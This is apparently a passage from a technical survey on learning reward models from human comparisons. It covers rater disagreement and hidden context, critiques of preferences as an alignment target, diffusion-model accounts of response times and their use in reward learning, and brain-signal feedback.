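Suppose that 75% of raters think a risky answer is 2 points better than a cautious one, and the other 25% think it is 10 points worse. By the softmax rule, the first group chooses the risky answer 88% of the time, and the second almost never does. Together, they choose it 66% of the time, so a standard reward model scores the risky answer 0.7 points higher. But if points mean the same thing to everyone, the risky answer's average reward across raters is 1 point lower.

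Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to estimate a distribution of rewards for each answer. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context, and a developer can use the distributions to favour answers that few people would strongly dislike. The paper leaves open when such a method estimates the distribution accurately.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone can't determine the mixture of preferences among different raters. Suppose half of readers rank three poems A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all six rankings were equally common. Asking readers to pick the best of the three distinguishes the two cases, because nobody picks B in the first case and a third of readers do in the second. Developers who collect full rankings and then break them into pairs, as Ouyang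 and colleagues did, discard this information.

How much disagreement between raters matters depends on what their comparisons are used for. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses 10,461 comparisons between the outputs of six AI models, each judged twice by crowdworkers and twice by experts. The two groups disagreed substantially on individual comparisons, but their choices ranked the six models in the same order. Averaging over thousands of comparisons can hide such differences, particularly when a ranking has few entries. The paper estimates that the same disagreement would have an 86% chance of changing the order of a ten-model ranking. Disagreement matters more for a reward model, because it has to score individual answers, where the groups differed most. Such analyses are still rare, because few public datasets record what each rater chose.

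### Are preferences the right target?

The goal of better rater models is still to recover what people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems with broad uses.

They argue in part that people make systematic errors, such as weighing losses more heavily than gains. They suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. This gives analysts a reason to expect some errors and not others, which may help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating what people want from how they act.

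Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single number can represent what people value. They imagine someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say that either option is better, or that the two are equally good. If they were equally good, adding $100 to one option should decide the choice, but it probably wouldn't. The softmax rule can't distinguish being unable to compare two options from finding them equally good, because it represents both as a reward difference of zero. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments showing that some people have such gaps in their preferences. If a comparison doesn't let people report a gap, the reward model will learn scores from their forced answer as it would from any other.

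They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons, which a choice alone doesn't record. Someone may prefer a funny answer to a careful one when chatting, but prefer the careful one when asking about a medicine. In their account, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then decides. The weighing depends on the context, and people's values change over time, so a reward learned in one setting may be a poor guide in another.

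They propose that developers align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Their argument is philosophical, and they offer no experiment in which a system built this way does better than one trained on preferences. Someone would also have to judge whether an answer meets the standard, and one way to do that is to compare two answers. The contractors who trained InstructGPT already followed written priorities. A developer could accept much of this argument and still use the choice model, with scores that measure how well an answer meets a standard instead of how much people like it.

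Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward for narrow tasks in which people readily weigh considerations against each other, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. The case for a simple noise model is also strongest for these tasks. Jeon and colleagues use a maximum-entropy argument to derive the softmax rule from the modest assumption that people settle for options that are, on average, within some distance of the best. If option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0, an average shortfall of 0.27 points from the best option gives a β of 1, and a shortfall of 0.12 gives a β of 2.

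With enough data, even a choice rule that fits people's choices less well may produce good behaviour. In the delivery experiment from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, both the regret rule and the partial-return rule led to nearly optimal driving with about 180 or more training comparisons. The regret rule succeeded more often than the partial-return rule with about 18 to 90 comparisons.

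This defence is much weaker when people's errors consistently favour the wrong option. In Horter and colleagues' simulations, collecting more of the same biased answers would only have entrenched the reward model's mistakes. In the delivery experiment, the researchers could also check the learned reward against a known one. Chatbot developers have no such check, so they can't tell from a good fit to raters' choices whether the remaining errors are harmless.

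## 1978 to 2026: what response times add to choices

A computer that records which poem a reader picks can also record how long they took. In *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (1978), the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed the diffusion model, which predicts both choices and response times. He used it to explain how people decide whether an item was on a list they had studied.

In the simplest version of the model, a person choosing between A and B gathers noisy evidence over time. The running total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at an average rate v, which represents the strength of the preference, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses A if the total reaches a threshold a, and B if it reaches −a. A more cautious person has a higher a.

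### Moving dots and snacks

Some of the best-known support comes from monkeys that judged which way a cloud of flickering dots was moving and answered with an eye movement. In 2002 Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen recorded from the lateral intraparietal area, where other researchers had looked for value signals. Firing rose gradually before the eye movement, and faster when more dots moved together. It reached about the same level just before the monkey answered, as it would if it tracked a total that climbs to a threshold.

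The interpretation is disputed. In 2015 Kenneth Latimer and colleagues argued that many of these neurons jump suddenly from one firing rate to another, and that averaging over trials makes the jumps look like a ramp. A year later, Leor Katz and colleagues silenced the area and found that monkeys judged the dots about as well as before. The diffusion model can still describe the decision correctly, but these neurons may not produce it.

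Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel (2010) extended the model to goods in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*. Thirty-nine people rated snacks, then chose between pairs of them while a camera tracked their eyes. In this version, the drift depends on the ratings and on where the person is looking, and each snack counts for only about 30% of its value while the person looks at the other one.

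Suppose the snack on the left is rated 4 and the one on the right is rated 5. While the person looks left, the evidence moves left at a rate proportional to 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. While they look right, it moves right at a rate proportional to 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8. Someone who divides their gaze equally will tend to choose the snack on the right, but someone who looks left 65% of the time will tend to choose the one on the left. An analyst who doesn't record gaze would mistake this difference in gaze for a difference in value.

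### From the diffusion model to softmax

The simple model with constant drift leads to the softmax rule. We can see this by dividing time into very short steps. In each step, the evidence moves up by a small distance h with probability p, and otherwise moves down by h.

1. If the threshold is N steps from the start, every path that ends in a choice of A has exactly N more upward steps than downward ones.
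2. Reversing every step gives a mirror-image path that ends in a choice of B after the same length of time. The original path is [p/(1 − p)]ᴺ times as probable as its mirror image.
3. This ratio is the same for every path, so it is also the odds of choosing A over B.
4. With noise of standard size, each step lasts h² units of time, and a drift of v requires p = (1 + vh)/2. Since N = a/h, the log-odds are (a/h) × ln[(1 + vh)/(1 − vh)]. As h shrinks, this approaches 2av.

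Therefore

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

This is the softmax rule with v as the reward difference and 2a as the inverse temperature, so a more cautious person chooses more consistently. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) make the same point to economists in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, writing that the diffusion model without response times is the logit model economists already use. The derivations of the softmax rule from random utility and from maximum entropy do not model response times.

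The average decision time follows from one more step. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, so that the average choice is P(A) − P(B), which equals tanh(av). The evidence at the moment of decision is then a × tanh(av) on average. Noise averages out, so this must also equal the drift multiplied by the mean time:

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

Dividing the average choice by the mean time gives v/a. The table shows the predictions for a = 1.

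| Drift v | P(better option) | Average choice | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.33 |

It is hard to tell a drift of 2 from a drift of 3 using choices, because people almost always pick the better option in both cases. If the gap has to equal two standard errors, an experimenter needs about 290 comparisons to tell them apart using choices and about 18 using response times. Choices work better for weak preferences. Telling a drift of 0 from 0.5 takes about 19 comparisons using choices and about 460 using response times.

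Response times can also separate caution from strength of preference. The two readers from earlier prefer poem A to poem B 73% and 88% of the time. If both have a threshold of 1, the second reader has twice the drift of the first and decides in 0.76 units of time on average. If the second reader instead has the same drift as the first but twice the threshold, they take 3.05 units on average.

However, the model fixes the size of the noise by convention. Doubling a person's drift, threshold and noise together would leave their choices and response times unchanged. To conclude that one person cares more than another, the analyst still has to assume that both people have the same noise.

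### Learning rewards from choices and times

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) brought a simplified diffusion model into preference learning. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, and that the time spent on anything other than deciding is constant and known. For each pair of options, their method divides the average choice by the average decision time to estimate v/a, the drift rate divided by the threshold. An ordinary linear regression of these estimates on the features then gives the weights. The unknown threshold only rescales the utilities, so it doesn't affect which option is best.

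Their formulas imply that response times add a lot of information when preferences are strong. For a single pair with a = 1 and a drift of 3, 100 comparisons with times are as informative as about 3,400 without them. At a drift of 0.5, they are as informative as about 118. When the method pools many pairs, the theory gives only an upper limit on its error, so it doesn't show whether times help when preferences are weak. In simulations with weak preferences, times helped little but did no harm.

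Li and colleagues then gave a program a fixed number of seconds to find a person's favourite option. Close comparisons used up more of that time because people take longer over them. The tests used data from 42 people choosing between food gambles, 31 people comparing snacks with a fixed reference snack, and the 39 people in Krajbich's experiment. In all three, the program found the favourite more reliably with choices and response times than with choices alone. But diffusion models fitted to each person generated these choices and times, so the tests confirm that the method works if the model is right.

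Li and colleagues need repeated answers to each question in order to average them. Developers of reward models usually have one answer per pair, so they would have to predict the mean time for each pair, and errors in that prediction would distort the reward. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a training loss that limits the damage. The developer first makes a rough estimate r₀ of the reward difference and a rough estimate t of the mean time. A model then learns r by minimising the average of

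[Y − (T − t) r₀ − r t]²

where Y is the choice (+1 or −1) and T is the observed decision time.

Suppose the true drift is 2 and the threshold is 1, so the mean time is 0.48, but the developer's estimate of that time is 10% too high. Dividing the average choice by this estimate gives a drift of 1.82, which is 9% too low. The new loss gives 1.98, even if r₀ is also 10% too low. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the two estimates, so it is small when both are small.

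For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method, which also uses response times, grows only polynomially. They assume that everyone shares one reward function. In one simulation with 2,000 comparisons and a threshold of 2.5, adding response times halved the squared error of the learned reward, from 20.2 to 10.1. Regret, the value lost by picking the wrong option, fell by only 18%. Much of the information in response times is about how far ahead the better option is, which doesn't change the pick.

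They also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images generated from text. The method again did better than using choices alone, but a program had supplied both the choices and the response times.

### When the raters differ

Response times may be most valuable when data come from many anonymous people. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time will tell*, showed that response times can reveal a preference without any assumption about how the noise in utility is distributed. Choices alone can't, because someone might choose A 60% of the time by small margins and B 40% of the time by large ones, in which case B could have the higher average utility.

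Suppose instead that quicker choices reflect larger differences in utility, and that people choose A more often than B within half a second, within one second, and within any other time limit. Then utility differences above any given size favour A more often than B, so A must have the higher average utility.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) applies the diffusion model to the problem of hidden context. In the earlier example of a risky and a cautious answer, the pooled choices favoured the risky one despite its lower average reward. With a threshold of 1, the 75% of raters who preferred the risky answer have a drift of 1 and take 0.76 units of time on average, while the 25% who objected to it have a drift of −5 and take 0.20.

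Dividing the average choice by the average time still gives 0.52 here, although the average drift is −0.5. Echenique and colleagues instead multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its response time, and then take the average. They prove that this gives the correct average drift for any mixture of people, even if each person answers only once. For a threshold of 1, the weight is 9 for an answer that took 0.1 units of time, 1.0 for one that took 0.5 and 0.16 for one that took 1.

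The method requires everyone to have the same threshold, which it estimates mainly from the quickest answers. If some raters are more cautious, their slowness will look like indifference. It also weights fast answers heavily, so a rater who clicks without reading could do more harm than one who gets distracted.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller amount of money today and $10 after a delay. They estimated the weights each person gave to money and delay from that person's choices, and used the average of these weights as the target. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the cosine similarity to the target (1 means the same direction) was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without them, which correspond to errors of roughly 4 and 7 degrees. The improvement was consistent but small, because choices alone already did well on this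 task.

A model could also adapt to each person. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) trained a small language model, GPT-2, to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones. On the food gambles, given 16 examples from a person outside the training data, it predicted 63.1% of choices correctly without response times and 70.5% with them. With only four examples, it predicted 58.1% and 60.5%. In a simulation, adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on unfamiliar people from 69.4% to 87.5%, but lowered it on familiar people from 92.5% to 90.5%.

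Sun and colleagues also prove that a simplified network can't adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone. This is a limitation of that network, because in their setting an ordinary logistic regression on enough of the new person's choices would recover the reward.

### Raters of language models

All the human data so far concern food or money, which people can judge in a second or two. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested real response times from people comparing chatbot answers, using MultiPref, a dataset with 227 crowdworkers and four judgements of each comparison.

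Their method uses only the order of the response times. It ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger reward differences. The training loss applies Luce's rule repeatedly, first to pick the comparison with the largest difference, then the next largest, and so on. A difference of zero is always placed last. With only one comparison, the loss is the same as for Bradley–Terry. In simulations, the method matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data.

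Response times did not help on MultiPref, which provides the most direct evidence about people who rate language-model outputs. Agreement between raters was a much better guide to the strength of a preference, and using it in the same method raised the score on a standard test of reward models by 3 percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were uninformative because raters also had to state how strong their preference was, judge several qualities separately and justify their choice. A simpler task might produce more informative times.

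Reading time can also hide differences in decision time. At 240 words a minute, two answers of 200 words take 100 seconds to read. If reading times had a standard deviation of 10 seconds, an experimenter would need almost 18,000 comparisons to detect the 0.15-second difference between drifts of 2 and 3 in the table, taking its time unit as one second. People may deliberate longer over texts than over snacks, which would make the difference easier to detect. But they also form opinions as they read, so it is unclear when the decision begins.

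Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Time spent on other steps.** Seeing the options and pressing a key took between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds on average in Li and colleagues' three datasets. Leaving this time in made little difference to their results. It shrinks the estimated gaps between strong preferences but usually preserves their order. Sawarni and colleagues prove that their loss is also insensitive to small errors in this quantity, though they note that it may vary with the text in language tasks.
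- **Reading time.** Kaufmann and colleagues compared times only within one rater and among texts of similar length. This removes differences in reading speed between people, but it wasn't enough on MultiPref.
- **Distraction.** Researchers can discard extreme times. For one snack dataset, Li and colleagues excluded answers faster than 0.2 seconds or more than five standard deviations slower than average. They also suggest using eye tracking to check attention, which would be hard to do with online raters.

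Developers would also have to start recording times. Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets for training language models don't include them.

### Brain signals as feedback

Some researchers have trained agents on brain activity instead of explicit choices. When a person sees a machine make a mistake, electrodes on the scalp pick up a characteristic change in voltage, called an error-related potential, within about half a second. A program learns to recognise this signal in a particular person's recordings, and its output serves as the reward for a reinforcement-learning agent.

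Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues (2015) used this method in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*. People watched a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one move, and silently judged whether each movement went towards a target. The devices used the decoded signals to learn to reach the targets. In a 2017 study by Su Kyoung Kim and colleagues, a robot learned which action to perform for each of a person's hand gestures. The program recognised errors with about 90% accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect actions. Tests with seven people showed that the robot could learn the right pairings.

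At 90% accuracy, two favourable readings raise the probability that an action is correct from 50% to 99%. At 75% accuracy, it takes four to reach 99%. This assumes the program's mistakes are independent. If it regularly misreads the response to one kind of action, more readings won't correct the error.

These tasks had few possible actions, and the person could see at once whether each was right. An error signal doesn't show which of two acceptable results is better, and there is no single moment when the reader of a long chatbot answer sees a mistake. A button press conveys the same judgment more reliably, so brain signals are most promising for people who can't easily press a button, or for tasks that need feedback too often to give by hand.
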